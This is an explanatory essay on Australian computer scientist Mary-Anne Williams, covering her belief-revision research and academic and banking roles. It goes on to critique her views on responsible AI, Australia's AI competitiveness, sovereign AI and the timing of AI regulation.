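# Mary-Anne Williams on governing AI innovation

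## Who is Mary-Anne Williams, and what did they do at UNSW?

Mary-Anne Williams is an Australian computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence (AI) and how organisations use it. Williams held a chair in innovation at the business school of the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney from 2020, and founded the school's Business AI Lab in 2022. In May 2026 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest lender, named Williams its first Chief AI Scientist. Williams has also written and spoken about AI governance, meaning the laws, standards, policies and internal controls that determine how people build and use AI.

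Williams has never been a regulator and has published only a modest amount on governance: a journal paper, an essay for a national academy, and some articles and talks for managers. This work deserves attention mainly because of Williams's position. Williams came to the subject from formal logic, earned a law degree, taught business students, and now leads AI research at a bank. According to Williams's current UNSW profile, Williams shapes how AI reaches more than 18 million Australians through that job.

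### How a machine should change its mind

Williams finished a doctorate in AI at the University of Sydney in 1994. Williams's early papers are about belief revision, the study of what a reasoning system should do when it learns something that contradicts what it already believes. Researchers usually start by representing a system's beliefs as a set of sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* explains. Adding or removing one sentence can then force changes in others, for instance to keep the set consistent.

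Suppose a parcel company's computer has a record that the depot scanned parcel 7 this morning, and a rule that every parcel scanned in the morning leaves by noon. The computer infers that parcel 7 has left. At one o'clock a worker finds it on the shelf.

In symbols, the system believed *s* (scanned) and *s → d* (if scanned, then dispatched), so it also believed *d*. It then learned *not-d*. The sentences *s*, *s → d* and *not-d* cannot all be true, but logic alone doesn't determine whether the system should drop the record, the rule, or both. Dropping both would break the principle of minimal change, under which a system gives up no more than it must. In *Iterated Theory Base Change*, Williams (1995) proposed a computer model of repeated revision based on this principle.

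To choose between the record and the rule, the system needs to rank how firmly it holds each. Suppose its designers give the record a weight of 0.9, because scanners rarely make mistakes, and the rule a weight of 0.6, because vans run late. The system then keeps the record and gives up the rule. Logicians call this kind of ranking "epistemic entrenchment".

The standard conditions for rational revision come from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM theory its name. Peppas and Williams (1995) pointed out in *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change* that these conditions define a class of acceptable revisions but don't provide a way to construct one. Entrenchment is one way to construct a revision, and Peppas and Williams added another, which orders possible states of the world instead of sentences.

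The parcel system has dropped its rule, but to handle any further surprise it needs an updated ranking as well as an updated list of beliefs. Williams and Foo, in *Determining Explanations using Transmutations*, called the step from one ranking to the next a "transmutation". Some of this work became software. Williams and Sims, in *SATEN*, described a revision engine that ran in a web browser and used whatever ranking its user typed in.

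Williams did part of this research in a department of management, at the University of Newcastle in New South Wales, so the later move to a business school was a smaller change than it looks. The research also had a practical motive. Williams (1997) argued in *Anytime Belief Revision* that an intelligent agent has to be good at revising its beliefs rationally.

### Robots, law and explanation

Before UNSW, Williams spent 18 years as founder and director of the Innovation and Enterprise Research Lab at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), according to her UNSW BusinessThink author page, *Mary-Anne Williams*. It was known as the Magic Lab. Computerworld's *UTS launches AI research centre* says the lab worked on disruptive technologies such as socially aware robots. Doctoral students there worked on questions that are now part of AI governance. One studied how to build ethics into a social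 robot's decisions, and another studied how to manage privacy in photos and videos on social media.

Williams also studied law. According to Stanford Law School's *Mary-Anne Williams*, Williams completed a Master of Laws in innovation, law and technology at the University of Edinburgh in 2008 and has been a fellow of CodeX, Stanford's centre for law and computing, since 2009. By 2018, a conference biography from Stanford Law School listed intellectual property law, privacy law and robot ethics among Williams's specialities, along with knowledge representation.

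In 2018 Williams and colleagues also launched an AI Policy Hub. Williams describes it on the UNSW profile in a single sentence, saying it would clarify urgent issues raised by AI and explore solutions, so it is hard to say what the hub achieved. That November Williams spoke on AI to Australia's national academies at Government House in Sydney, and the talk became the 2019 journal paper on how Australia could lead in AI.

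Belief revision's most direct link to AI governance is explanation, a word already in the title of the paper with Foo. If someone asks why the parcel system abandoned its noon rule, the complete answer is that the parcel on the shelf contradicted the rule and the system gave the scanner more weight. A manager who disagrees can raise the rule's weight from 0.6 to 0.95 and see the outcome change.

Williams writes on the UNSW profile that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with limited human direction, rely on unknown data and on statistical models that even their creators cannot fully explain. This is why Williams works on explainable AI, which aims to make a system's decisions understandable to the people who use them or live with the results. Williams says that people need explanations before they will trust an AI recommendation enough to act on it, and that regulators expect firms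 to show that their algorithms comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law.

Williams says in the profile that AI cannot explain its predictions to humans. That wording is now dated, because current chatbots will give a reason for almost anything when asked. But the reason they give may not be the one that produced the answer.

The other strand is alignment, which for Williams means fitting AI to human preferences and expectations. It also has some continuity with Williams's earlier work. Gärdenfors, the G in AGM, was a partner on four of Williams's Australian Research Council grants between 2002 and 2018. The earliest was based on the idea that agents must share concepts, and attach the same meanings to them, before they can communicate. The last was based on the criticism that the theory behind intelligent agents does not ensure rational decisions in complex, real settings. Williams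 now asks how and why *people* change their minds, and how designers might use the answer to build AI that people want to work with.

I would not push the continuity too far, since it lies in the questions more than the techniques.

A ranking of sentences does not carry over to a neural network with billions of parameters. Alignment in this sense is largely a workplace matter of whether a system does what its users and their organisation expect.

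### The chair, the lab and the institute

UNSW (2020) announced in October 2020 that Williams would take up the Michael Crouch Chair in Innovation, in the business school's School of Management. Michael Crouch, a businessman and philanthropist who died in 2018, had given $2 million to establish the chair, which had been vacant since 2016. The role was to grow entrepreneurship across the university and encourage innovative thinking in Australia. Williams said the main focus would be energising the UNSW community in innovation and entrepreneurship. The chair was meant to increase innovation, and its job description did not include AI regulation, which is useful context for reading Williams on governance.

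Williams almost certainly no longer holds the chair, though the sources conflict. An older version of the UNSW profile, *Professor Mary-Anne Williams*, opens with the chair. The bank's May 2026 announcement also gave it as a current post, and the academy's fellowship page, ATSE's *Professor Mary-Anne Williams*, still lists it. The current UNSW profile has the Commonwealth Bank job in its place and doesn't mention the chair in the biography. That profile is the better guide because it postdates the move and fellowship pages are often out of date. It doesn't say when the chair ended, so the dates can't be given more exactly than "2020 to 2026".

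Williams founded the UNSW Business AI Lab in 2022 and led it until 2026. "Business AI" here means building AI into a company's strategy and judging it by business results and customers' experience, not by technical scores alone. The lab's stated mission is to unlock the benefits of "safe, responsible and equitable Business AI". It counts more than 80 academics from across the business school, in fields from taxation and auditing to marketing, so it seems to be more a network of existing staff than a conventional laboratory.

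Under Williams the lab had three research areas, and the UNSW Business AI Lab attached questions to each:

- Business AI and people: how to build AI skills, improve decisions, encourage teamwork between people and AI, and manage change.
- Equitable and responsible business AI: how to use AI safely, align it with human values, ensure fairness and handle data legally and ethically.
- Business AI strategy and innovation: how a firm can use AI to transform itself, and how AI might drive new start-ups.

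Governance was therefore one research area alongside two about adoption and growth. The lab has continued without its founder. In a newer message, Paul Andon, dean of the business school, sets four priorities: higher education, research, business value and workforce upskilling. Andon mentions governing AI responsibly as part of the lab's general focus, but it no longer has its own heading.

Williams was also deputy director of the UNSW AI Institute from 2022. The institute is a much broader body, with more than 350 researchers from all faculties, including engineering, medicine, law and the arts, who work with industry and government on safe and human-centred AI, according to the Australian government's AI directory entry *UNSW AI Institute*. iTnews' *UNSW launches AI institute* reported that the university created it to connect its many existing AI researchers with one another and make them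 easier for outsiders to approach. The biography on Williams' current profile describes the deputy directorship as a past role, but a list further down the page still shows it as current.

### The move to the Commonwealth Bank

The bank announced the appointment on 18 May 2026. CommBank's *Commonwealth Bank appoints leading AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams* (2026) describes a role leading a team of "Distinguished AI Scientists", who specialise in machine learning, responsible AI, AI security and generative AI (AI that produces new text, images or other content). The role also includes shaping the bank's research agenda, attracting and developing researchers, and supporting responsible AI across the bank. Williams promised to focus on responsible innovation and on "advancing our understanding of the societal implications of AI". The later UNSW profile describes a wider remit that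 includes the bank's AI Labs, AI Practice and AI Capability groups. Williams works at the bank with Ranil Boteju, the Chief AI Officer.

Sunny reported for Reuters, in *Commonwealth Bank of Australia names Mary-Anne Williams as chief AI scientist*, that the bank gave no start date. Alvaro (2026), in *CBA appoints inaugural chief AI scientist*, put the start in June. By 28 July, CommBank (2026) was quoting Williams as its Chief AI Scientist in an article about a research talk to staff.

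Williams founded the UNSW Business AI Lab and was about to leave it four years later when the subheading of The Next Web's *CBA names AI researcher Professor Mary-Anne Williams as Chief AI Scientist* wrongly stated that Williams "joins the UNSW Business AI Lab". Williams still has some ties to the university, and the profile lists a research grant on managing AI agents that runs to 2029.

Williams already had close ties to the bank. It was an industry partner of the Magic Lab and topped up the scholarships of some of the lab's doctoral students, and from 2022 Williams sat on the advisory board of Kit, a company the bank owns. These ties don't discredit what Williams wrote as a professor. But the bank is a large user of AI and has an obvious interest in how Australia regulates it, so readers should take that into account when weighing Williams's statements since May 2026.

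### Responsible AI and Australia's eight principles

All of these jobs involve "responsible AI", a term Williams defined in *Australia's unfair advantage in the new global wave of AI innovation*, a 2023 essay for the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering. Williams describes it as a commitment to design, develop, deploy and oversee AI in line with ethical principles, putting the safety, rights, values and interests of all stakeholders first. Under this definition, responsible AI follows guidelines, standards, regulations and laws, and takes account of ecological, social and economic effects. It also requires reliable, secure systems and continuous monitoring for bias, attacks and changing social needs.

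This definition is broad, but Williams does not address the hard question of whose interests should prevail when stakeholders' interests conflict, as those of a bank's shareholders and a rejected loan applicant might. She also lists binding law alongside voluntary guidelines without saying who enforces either.

Australia had an official list of ethical principles by then. The Australian Government's *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019) contains eight, all voluntary:

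- Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI should do good for individuals, society and the environment.
- Human-centred values: it should respect human rights, diversity and personal autonomy.
- Fairness: it should be inclusive and accessible and should not discriminate unfairly.
- Privacy protection and security: it should uphold privacy rights and keep data safe.
- Reliability and safety: it should work as intended.
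- Transparency and explainability: people should be able to tell when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them.
- Contestability: people should have a timely way to challenge an AI system that significantly affects them.
- Accountability: identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it.

The government now refers to these principles in the past tense. In October 2025 it published the Guidance for AI Adoption, a simpler set of six practices for industry that builds on the principles.

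Williams's definition covers most of the same points but mentions neither explanation nor contestability. The omission is odd, given that Williams calls unexplained AI an urgent problem. The most likely reason is lack of space, since the definition fills only a short panel beside the essay. The two ideas depend on each other. The Australian Government adds that a challenge can only be effective if people have enough access to the information available to the algorithm and the inferences it made. For example, a loan applicant who can't find out why the bank's system rejected the application has little basis for challenging the decision.

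## How does Williams think Australia should compete in AI?

Williams (2019), in *The Artificial Intelligence race*, argued that Australia could lead in AI by using what it already had: sound laws, good education, a fairly inclusive society and a public that takes up new technology quickly. In the 2023 academy essay, Williams called strengths like these Australia's "unfair advantage", a phrase start-up founders use for something their rivals can't easily copy. Williams does not think Australia should try to train more computer scientists than the United States or China, which it cannot do.

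The 2019 paper is urgent in tone, but Williams doesn't say how anyone would know that Australia was leading the AI race. She defines the race as a competition for talent, technology, control, power, profit and several other things.

### Five risks and four strategies

Williams sorts the risks of AI into five kinds:

- **Economic:** automation may hurt jobs and wages. Williams compares it with the British industrial revolution, when technology boomed and wages stagnated for 80 years.
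- **Privacy:** companies leak or sell personal data, and authoritarian governments use AI for surveillance.
- **Safety:** badly designed systems make mistakes, like the image classifiers that confused dogs with muffins.
- **Security:** attackers use AI for phishing and propaganda, or hack the AI that runs a power grid.
- **Social:** biased training data leads to discrimination, and manipulation at scale threatens democracy.

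The difference between safety and security is intent. If a grid fails because its AI misread a sensor, that is a safety failure, and better testing might have prevented it. If the grid fails because an intruder fed the AI a false reading, that is a security failure and calls for better defences.

At a 2022 masterclass for managers, Williams listed four risks and left out safety, according to UNSW BusinessThink's *Steer it*. The 2023 essay lists all five again, so she had probably shortened the list rather than changed her mind. Safety was an odd omission, though, because managers have more control over whether their own system works than over the labour market.

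Williams then names four challenges that Australia must meet in order to lead, with a strategy for each.

| Challenge | What Williams saw going wrong | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and governance | The profit motive drives AI, with little oversight | Set and enforce policy that rewards trustworthy AI |
| Power and access | A few companies control services and act as regulators | Prevent abuses of power and give everyone access to AI's benefits |
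| Responsible AI | Engineers have few standards to work to | Build AI that is transparent, accountable, fair and explainable |
| Education and training | Too few people have AI skills, in law and business as well as engineering | Build competitive training programmes and national capability |

Williams says that Australia must pursue all four together because each affects the others. For example, companies will build responsible AI only if government provides incentives and sets legal limits, and the country will train the right number of experts only if government plans and pays for it. But in both examples government policy comes first, which is a better reason to start with policy than to do everything at once.

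The best defence of the claim is that partial programmes waste money. Williams warns against training too many AI engineers as well as too few, and a country that trained thousands without a local industry to employ them would lose many overseas. But a minister with a limited budget would need to know what to fund first, and Williams gives no order of priority or costs. The paper calls for "aggressive targets" but doesn't set any.

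Williams's argument is also somewhat circular. She says that being at the forefront of AI is the best way to reduce its risks, and that reducing the risks is how Australia gets to the forefront. Both could be true, but a country that is well behind still needs a place to start.

### Why readiness can help foreign suppliers

By 2019, Australian households, firms and agencies had spent heavily on digital technology. Williams thought this made the country ready for AI, but called this readiness a "two-edged sword".

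In 2023 Williams wrote that Australia had invested in digital systems without supporting its own AI research and companies, and that sales across the economy had already gone abroad as a result. For example, a hospital that has moved its X-rays from film to digital files has done much of the slow, expensive work needed to use AI, and any company with AI that reads X-rays well can now sell to it. If no Australian company has such a product, the hospital will buy from a foreign one, which may also get access to the data.

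Readiness favours whoever has a working product, and sometimes that is a local firm. South Australia's public imaging service, for example, uses a chest X-ray reader from Harrison.ai, a Sydney company, at all its sites, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025). A government fund bought a $32 million stake in the company in January 2025. Williams also gives little weight to the benefits for buyers. A hospital that reads scans faster is better off wherever the software comes from.

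Williams used the 2018–19 federal budget to show how little Australia was spending on AI. The budget gave AI A$29.9 million over four years, which is about A$7.5 million a year, or roughly 30 cents for each of 25 million people. The money was for a technology roadmap, a standards framework, a national ethics framework, research projects and doctoral scholarships.

Canada is a fair comparison. Its national AI strategy was worth C$125 million over five years. For a population of 37 million, that is about 68 Canadian cents per person per year, a little more than twice the Australian figure.

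Some of the paper's other international figures are unusable. One chart lists US$200 billion over five years for DARPA, the US defence research agency. The table beside it lists US$2 billion for the entire Defence Department in 2019, and the AI campaign that DARPA announced in 2018 was worth about US$2 billion in total, so the chart is probably wrong by a factor of 100. The table also lists the Chinese government's investment as "1 RMB". This looks like a garbled version of the chart's one trillion RMB, which is a target for the size of China's AI industry, not a government budget.

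### The unfair advantage

By 2023 American companies were releasing one generative AI product after another, and Williams took this as evidence of how far Australia had fallen behind. In a collection of essays on responsible AI, Williams wrote that Australia needed homegrown expertise and technology, and that it was not enough to apply other countries' AI and work on making it "safe and responsible". But "homegrown" could mean anything from a large language model to a specialised medical tool, and their costs differ greatly.

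Williams lists Australia's advantages as the rule of law, stable politics, democratic principles, a diverse society, a growing innovation sector, good universities and a population that likes new technology. Williams adds that Australia leads in finance, medicine and health, where AI may have its biggest effects.

Williams's most ambitious claim about regulation is that democracy gives many groups a voice, so the rules it produces reflect a broad consensus, which "in turn enables rapid innovation". Williams doesn't explain that last step. Perhaps the idea is that widely supported rules survive a change of government, so a company can spend years on a product without worrying that the law will change. Williams does say elsewhere in the essay that investors need predictability. But consensus is slow to build, and Williams also says Australia must move fast.

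I think the list has two bigger problems. First, these strengths are not rare. Canada also has stable courts, good universities and a multicultural population, so it is hard to see what makes them "unfair". Williams could reply that the combination matters, and that Australia only needs to look different from the United States and China.

Second, Australia already had nearly all of them during the two decades in which, by Williams's own account, it fell behind. So they can't be enough on their own, and Williams accepts this by saying that Australia must "leverage" them with a vision and coordinated strategies. But then Australia's success would depend mostly on the strategies, which are the same four as in 2019.

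The essay also contradicts itself in places. Williams counts strong ties between universities and industry as an advantage, but complains a page earlier that the two don't collaborate enough. Williams also praises Australians' enthusiasm for adopting technology, but says the country has lagged in industry adoption.

### Can good laws make up for scarce computing power?

Building the most capable AI takes huge numbers of chips, a lot of capital and a small group of sought-after specialists. A good legal system might attract these, but it can't replace them.

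Some evidence supports Williams's prediction. Australia drew $10 billion of data-centre investment in 2024, second only to the United States, and between 2023 and 2025 companies announced plans that could grow to more than $100 billion. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources attributes this investment to the country's stable operating environment and clear legal protections, along with its land, renewable energy and access to advanced chips.

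However, private investors put only about $700 million into Australian AI firms in 2024, around a fourteenth as much, so stability has attracted far more investment in buildings than in local AI companies.

A data centre on Australian soil does not necessarily give Australians control of it, either. In an account published by the University of Oxford in July 2026, the engineer Amro Awad said that Britain hosts plenty of computing power but foreign cloud companies own and operate most of it. If Australia's new data centres follow the same pattern, the problem Williams sees with readiness will recur on a larger scale.

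The best reply is that Australia doesn't have to build the most powerful models. It can make specialised products for health, farming and mining, where local knowledge matters more and computing costs less. The Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) makes a similar argument. The institute assessed Australia on 103 AI capabilities because it thinks treating a country's AI as either sovereign or not leaves most countries powerless.

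This reply is convincing, but it supports a narrower claim than the one Williams made, because a country can do well in medical imaging and still rent nearly all the technology that work depends on.

### Does a diverse population produce diverse data?

Williams says that because Australia is so multicultural, it can make AI fairer by ensuring that it learns from diverse data. But AI learns from records, and some people leave far fewer records than others. About 40% of First Nations people are digitally excluded, compared with one in five Australians overall, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. And if Australians mostly use AI that foreign companies trained on foreign data, Australia's diversity would do little to make that AI fairer.

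Even data that match the population can produce an unfair system. Suppose a hospital trains an AI on data from 10,000 patients, of whom 400 belong to a group that makes up 4% of the population. The system is right 70% of the time for this group and 95% of the time for everyone else. Its overall accuracy is still 94%, so a manager who looks only at that number won't notice the problem.

Diversity doesn't entitle developers to people's data, either. The government has committed to Indigenous data sovereignty, which means First Nations communities control how others collect and use data about them. In Kakadu National Park, for example, Traditional Owners govern the data in a project that uses drones and AI to control an invasive grass.

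In her defence, Williams says only that Australia *can* train AI on diverse data, and she calls for better inclusion of women, people with disability and First Nations peoples. A diverse country has a better chance of collecting balanced data and finding out which people a system fails. But someone has to pay for that work, and a less diverse country could do some of it by buying or sharing data.

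### Keen users who don't trust AI

UNSW's *The high cost of waiting for certainty* reports a KPMG finding that Australians "lead the world in apprehension about AI". The article gives no percentages and urges managers to adopt AI, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, the finding counts against Williams's view that Australians' openness to technology is a national strength.

The figures on AI use support Williams more. Australia ranks third in the world, adjusted for population, in use of Claude, a chatbot made by the American company Anthropic, and more than a third of its small and medium-sized businesses have adopted AI, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports. However, adoption is uneven, at 40% of organisations in the cities and 29% in the regions. The ranking for Claude may also reflect a group of keen users more than the general public.

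People can use something often without trusting it, as many do with social media. Williams's evidence from smartphones and internet access is about use, and the KPMG finding is about attitudes, so both can be right. But the suggestion that a habit of adopting technology makes people good judges of its ethics goes too far.

Williams's best reply would be that wary customers help Australia compete. If Australians refuse to hand important decisions to AI until they have good reason to trust it, local companies will have to build more trustworthy products, which they can then sell elsewhere. This works only if customers can tell trustworthy products from those merely advertised as trustworthy. That requires independent testing or enforceable standards, so the argument depends on Williams's first strategy.

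### Sue Keay's case for sovereign AI

Sue Keay, director of the UNSW AI Institute, where Williams was deputy director, has made a more concrete proposal. In *Australia at the AI crossroads*, she argued in August 2025 that AI is infrastructure and that Australia should not simply import it. She wrote that a country that relies on foreign computing power and models also has to live with foreign rules, and will find it almost impossible to back out later.

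Keay wants Australia to build a shared national computing facility for researchers, small firms and public agencies. Government and industry would jointly fund AI models trained on Australian data, with safety audits and strong privacy protection. Government departments would buy Australian AI for health, justice and education, and independent evaluators would check that the money was well spent.

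Williams and Keay both fear dependence and want Australian values built into AI, but Williams starts from strengths the country already has, while Keay starts from things it lacks and would have to buy. Keay's plan for government purchasing also directly addresses the problem of readiness, because public hospitals that are ready for AI can be an Australian company's first big customers.

Free trade agreements are one obstacle to buying Australian. Hendry (2026), in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra*, reported that local technology companies and AI experts told a Senate committee in October 2026 that the government should buy Australian even if it has to bypass those agreements. The companies have a commercial interest in this policy because they would be the sellers.

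Keay's economic figures are the weakest part of the case. Keay cites a Productivity Commission estimate that adopting AI could add $116 billion to the economy each decade, then cites studies that put the gain at $200 billion a year, about 17 times as much. More importantly, both figures estimate the gain from using AI. Australia could get much of that benefit from imported products, so the figures don't show that it should build its own AI.

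The risk of losing access is a better argument. In July 2026 a committee of British MPs warned that foreign powers could cut UK scientists off from AI and other key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), which pointed to recent US restrictions. The committee's worry applies to Australia too. A national computing facility would give Australia some protection, though the facility would still need imported chips.

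### What Australia has committed since

In December 2025 the government published its National AI Plan. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counts more than $460 million for AI and related work, but describes it as "existing funding". Most of it, over $362 million, is research grants. Another $47 million is for a graduate training programme, $39.9 million for strengthening the AI sector, including the National AI Centre, and $17 million for helping smaller firms adopt AI. The total can't be fairly compared with Williams's 30 cents because the department doesn't give a common time period. A separate $1 billion is available for critical technologies, of which AI is one.

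The plan is more cautious on computing. The government will run GovAI, a secure Australian platform on which agencies can build their own AI tools, and is mapping the country's computing power to find gaps. The new AI Safety Institute has A$29.9 million, according to Global Government Forum's *Australian government releases national AI plan* (2025). The government gave the same amount to all of AI in 2018.

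The May 2026 budget added as much as $70 million in "AI Accelerator" grants, paid through an existing programme for joint research by universities and industry. Gliddon (2026) reported in *Australian government sets aside $50 million for 'AI Accelerator' funding round* that about $50 million of such funding will go towards at least one new AI research centre, in a round that starts in 2027. Changes to the research tax incentive may matter more, since the government expects young firms to do about $400 million a year in extra research as a result, across all fields, including AI.

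ACOLA (2026), the body that represents Australia's learned academies, noted that the same budget also cut $105 million over five years from the Industry Growth Program, and that Australia's Economic Accelerator, another research programme, would fund no new projects after 2025–26. Neither programme is only for AI, but both are relevant to Williams's complaint that Australia is poor at turning research into products.

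AIIA, the technology industry's main lobby group, complained in its *Federal Budget Analysis 2026/27* (2026) that the government was paying to use digital tools instead of building the capability to make them. The group's members would benefit from the spending it wants, but Williams had made much the same complaint about the private sector in 2019.

Britain has a £500 million Sovereign AI Fund for promising British companies, according to a minister's answer to Parliament collected in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That is about £7 (roughly A$14) per person, compared with about A$2.50 per Australian for the Accelerator grants. The programmes differ, so this is only a rough guide to scale.

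Since then the government has focused on foreign companies that want to train AI in Australia. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a September consultation paper from the prime minister's department, proposes requiring these companies to invest in local skills, research and innovation. It also defines sovereign AI capability broadly enough to include partnerships with leading AI firms and the adoption of AI across the economy. By that definition, Australia could increase its sovereign capability by buying more American AI, which is close to the opposite of what Williams and Keay want.

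In November 2026 a parliamentary committee went somewhat further, recommending that Australia reserve some computing capacity for domestic use and place conditions on companies that train advanced models there, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. Reserved capacity would give Australian researchers and firms some of what Keay's national facility was meant to provide, although a foreign company that owned the machines could still switch them off.

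## Does Williams want new AI laws?

Williams supports new AI laws in principle, but her statements between 2019 and 2023 differ on timing, and she doesn't name a particular law in any of them. In 2019 she wanted government to put legal limits on AI. In 2022 she reportedly thought it was too early for new rules, and in 2023 she liked the idea of a pause in AI development. All three statements predate Australia's 2024 proposal for binding duties on high-risk AI, so they don't show what she thinks of it. Nor do positions taken by UNSW or the Commonwealth Bank.

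### Companies as their own regulators

In 2019 Williams was worried that AI companies were already making the rules. They were deciding what counted as hate speech and how to deal with it, she wrote, and they acted only after crises such as mass shootings. She called self-regulation "non-existent" and said that even a live-streamed massacre had not made companies worry enough about their reputations to change their behaviour. She was probably referring to the March 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, which the gunman broadcast on Facebook.

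She objects to companies in this role because they have a conflict of interest. A company that holds customers' data, profits from it and sets the limits on its use has a reason to set those limits in its own favour. More capable staff or a better code of ethics would not remove that reason, so her argument suggests the need for an outside authority, and in her first strategy she looks to government.

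However, Williams doesn't say which uses of AI to restrict or which agency should enforce the limits. The "legal constraints" she asks for could mean a new AI statute or just firmer enforcement of privacy law. She also lists "flexible or non-existent regulation" among the things that tend to determine success in AI, and says China has an advantage in it. If that is right, legal limits would put Australia at some disadvantage in the race she wants it to win, and she never weighs that disadvantage.

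### The 2022 view that it was too early

UNSW BusinessThink reported that, at the 2022 masterclass for managers, Williams didn't want regulation to fall too far behind technology but thought it was not yet time to create new rules. This is the writer's paraphrase, and Williams's quoted words are milder. Williams called Australia's eight voluntary principles "a great place to start" and liked that a business can interpret them for itself and build on them.

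Room for interpretation helps managers but makes it harder to hold them to account. A lender that adopts the fairness principle, for example, could take fairness to mean that applicants with the same income and debts get the same answer, or that younger and older applicants get loans at similar rates. An algorithm can pass one of these tests and fail the other, so a lender that interprets the principle for itself can choose the test its algorithm passes.

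According to the article, Williams agreed with Ed Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner who had become a professor at the University of Technology Sydney. Santow argued that AI mostly lets people do familiar things in a new way, so most existing law already covers it. Governments should therefore clarify what current law requires before adding to it, and ethical principles can guide people where the law leaves gaps.

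The Robodebt scandal partly supports Santow. This automated government program raised false debts against many welfare recipients, and UNSW BusinessThink puts the cost of the class action settlement at $1.8 billion. Defeating it did not require an AI statute, because the government conceded in court in 2019 that one of the debts had no lawful basis. But by then the program had been running for more than three years. Even when existing law covers a harm, it may do little for the people affected until someone enforces it.

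Stela Solar, then director of the National AI Centre, focused more on agreement, saying that an agreed set of guidelines or regulations makes it easier for businesses to work together and so speeds up innovation. Many ethical frameworks are similar but not identical, and Solar thought the differences were stifling collaboration. For instance, a hospital and a software supplier that follow different frameworks first have to agree on whose tests and paperwork to accept. Solar also warned against a hugely complex set of regulations.

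This is a good argument for shared rules, but the rules need not be laws. A voluntary standard would work just as well if everyone adopted it. However, the firms least likely to adopt one are often those that most need it.

### The pause that did not happen

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The signatories wanted labs and independent experts to use the time to write shared safety rules, with outside experts checking compliance. If the labs would not pause quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

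In UNSW Business School's podcast *Privacy and Responsible AI* that year, Williams said a pause was probably not realistic but was a good idea. She said OpenAI had released ChatGPT before it could determine whether ChatGPT was safe, and even the people who built it had not known what would happen next. She expected the next major version to be much better than GPT-4 and did not think society was ready for it.

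The letter's signatories wanted a halt so that experts could write safety rules, while Williams wanted a pause to give everyone time to absorb what had happened and work out the right questions. She thought the danger was rushing into solutions. She didn't say whether governments should force labs to stop. She accepted that a pause would be wrong if generative AI could cure cancer tomorrow, but saw no sign of a benefit so large that it couldn't wait a few months.

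The other guest, Peter Leonard, a technology lawyer and part-time UNSW professor, saw "zero chance of a pause" because too much money was at stake. He cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI for language could raise global GDP by 7% over ten years. If the gain built up evenly, a six-month delay would keep world output about 0.35% lower during that decade, or roughly US$370 billion a year. A single lab would collect at most a fraction of that, but the money is still a strong reason not to be the first to stop.

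Leonard's prediction was correct. The labs kept training larger models, and OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. But the size of the potential reward doesn't show that a pause would have been a mistake, because labs would have the same reason to continue even if other people bore most of the risk.

Leonard instead wanted to move forward "carefully and deliberately", as a New South Wales government committee he served on was trying to do. Its members, who include lawyers, ethicists and data scientists, review state agencies' proposed uses of AI. They ask whether the data are good enough and whether people who rely on the results will get suitable warnings. A government can do this with its own agencies, but the committee had no power to stop OpenAI from releasing ChatGPT. Leonard also acknowledged that the new large models are much less transparent than older systems.

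### Did Williams change her mind?

There is a fairly strong case that Williams changed her mind. In 2019 she called waiting for more certainty Australia's "highest risk" and thought companies were unfit to regulate themselves. In 2022 she recommended starting with principles that each company interprets for itself, and reportedly advised waiting before making new rules. Australia had not passed an AI law in the meantime that might explain the difference. But her audience had changed from the national academies to managers, who may have been more pleased to hear that no new rules were needed.

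But the 2019 warning about waiting concerns Australia's whole AI strategy, not just legislation. Williams advises the country to experiment, act and learn quickly, and it can do all of that while it delays new legislation. In 2022 she described the principles as a start and didn't want the law to lag too far behind. In 2023 she wanted people to find the right questions before they rushed into solutions. Together, these statements suggest that businesses should begin with voluntary principles, everyone should learn what goes wrong, and government should then legislate. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 statements, so her more worried tone in 2023 may be a reasonable response to new evidence.

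This second reading fits Williams's own words better, since the sharpest contradiction depends on a reporter's paraphrase. But if her position is "not yet", she needs some way to tell when the time has come, and she doesn't offer one in any of these statements. She could have named a type of accident, for example, or a date for reviewing whether the voluntary principles were working.

Delay also harms competition. At a July 2024 roundtable described in UNSW BusinessThink's *Regulating AI in Australia*, the technology founder Alan Hsiao said entrepreneurs who dislike regulation should remember what happened with social media. A law passed only after one company has all the data and algorithms makes it harder for later entrants to compete. Hsiao wanted rules from the start so that all firms would compete on the same terms.

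### From a discussion paper to a promised regulator

Australia's government has also had trouble deciding when to legislate. In June 2023 it published a discussion paper on regulating AI. According to UNSW BusinessThink, respondents differed on how far regulation should go but broadly agreed on combining updates to existing law with some new law specific to AI.

In September 2024 the government issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard with ten "guardrails" and proposed making nearly the same ten compulsory for high-risk AI. For example, a company whose AI screened job applicants would have had to test the system, keep records, allow for human oversight and give rejected applicants a way to challenge the result. Unlike the voluntary standard, the proposal also required an assessment to show that the system complied.

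Ed Husic, then the industry minister, described this in *Press conference on AI guardrails policy* as "probably one of the most complex policy challenges" facing governments. Part of the difficulty is deciding what the law should cover. Raymond Sun, a technology lawyer, had pointed out at the July roundtable that a broad definition of AI would capture all software, while a narrow one would miss some high-risk systems.

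The compulsory guardrails never became law. Husic left the ministry in May 2025, and in December the National AI Plan went back to relying mainly on existing law. Under the plan's safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, each regulator deals with AI in its own field, and the AI Safety Institute tests models and advises the regulators. This is close to Santow's position and to the one Williams reportedly held in 2022. The department said the government would "not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation was needed but, like Williams, didn't say how anyone would know when it was.

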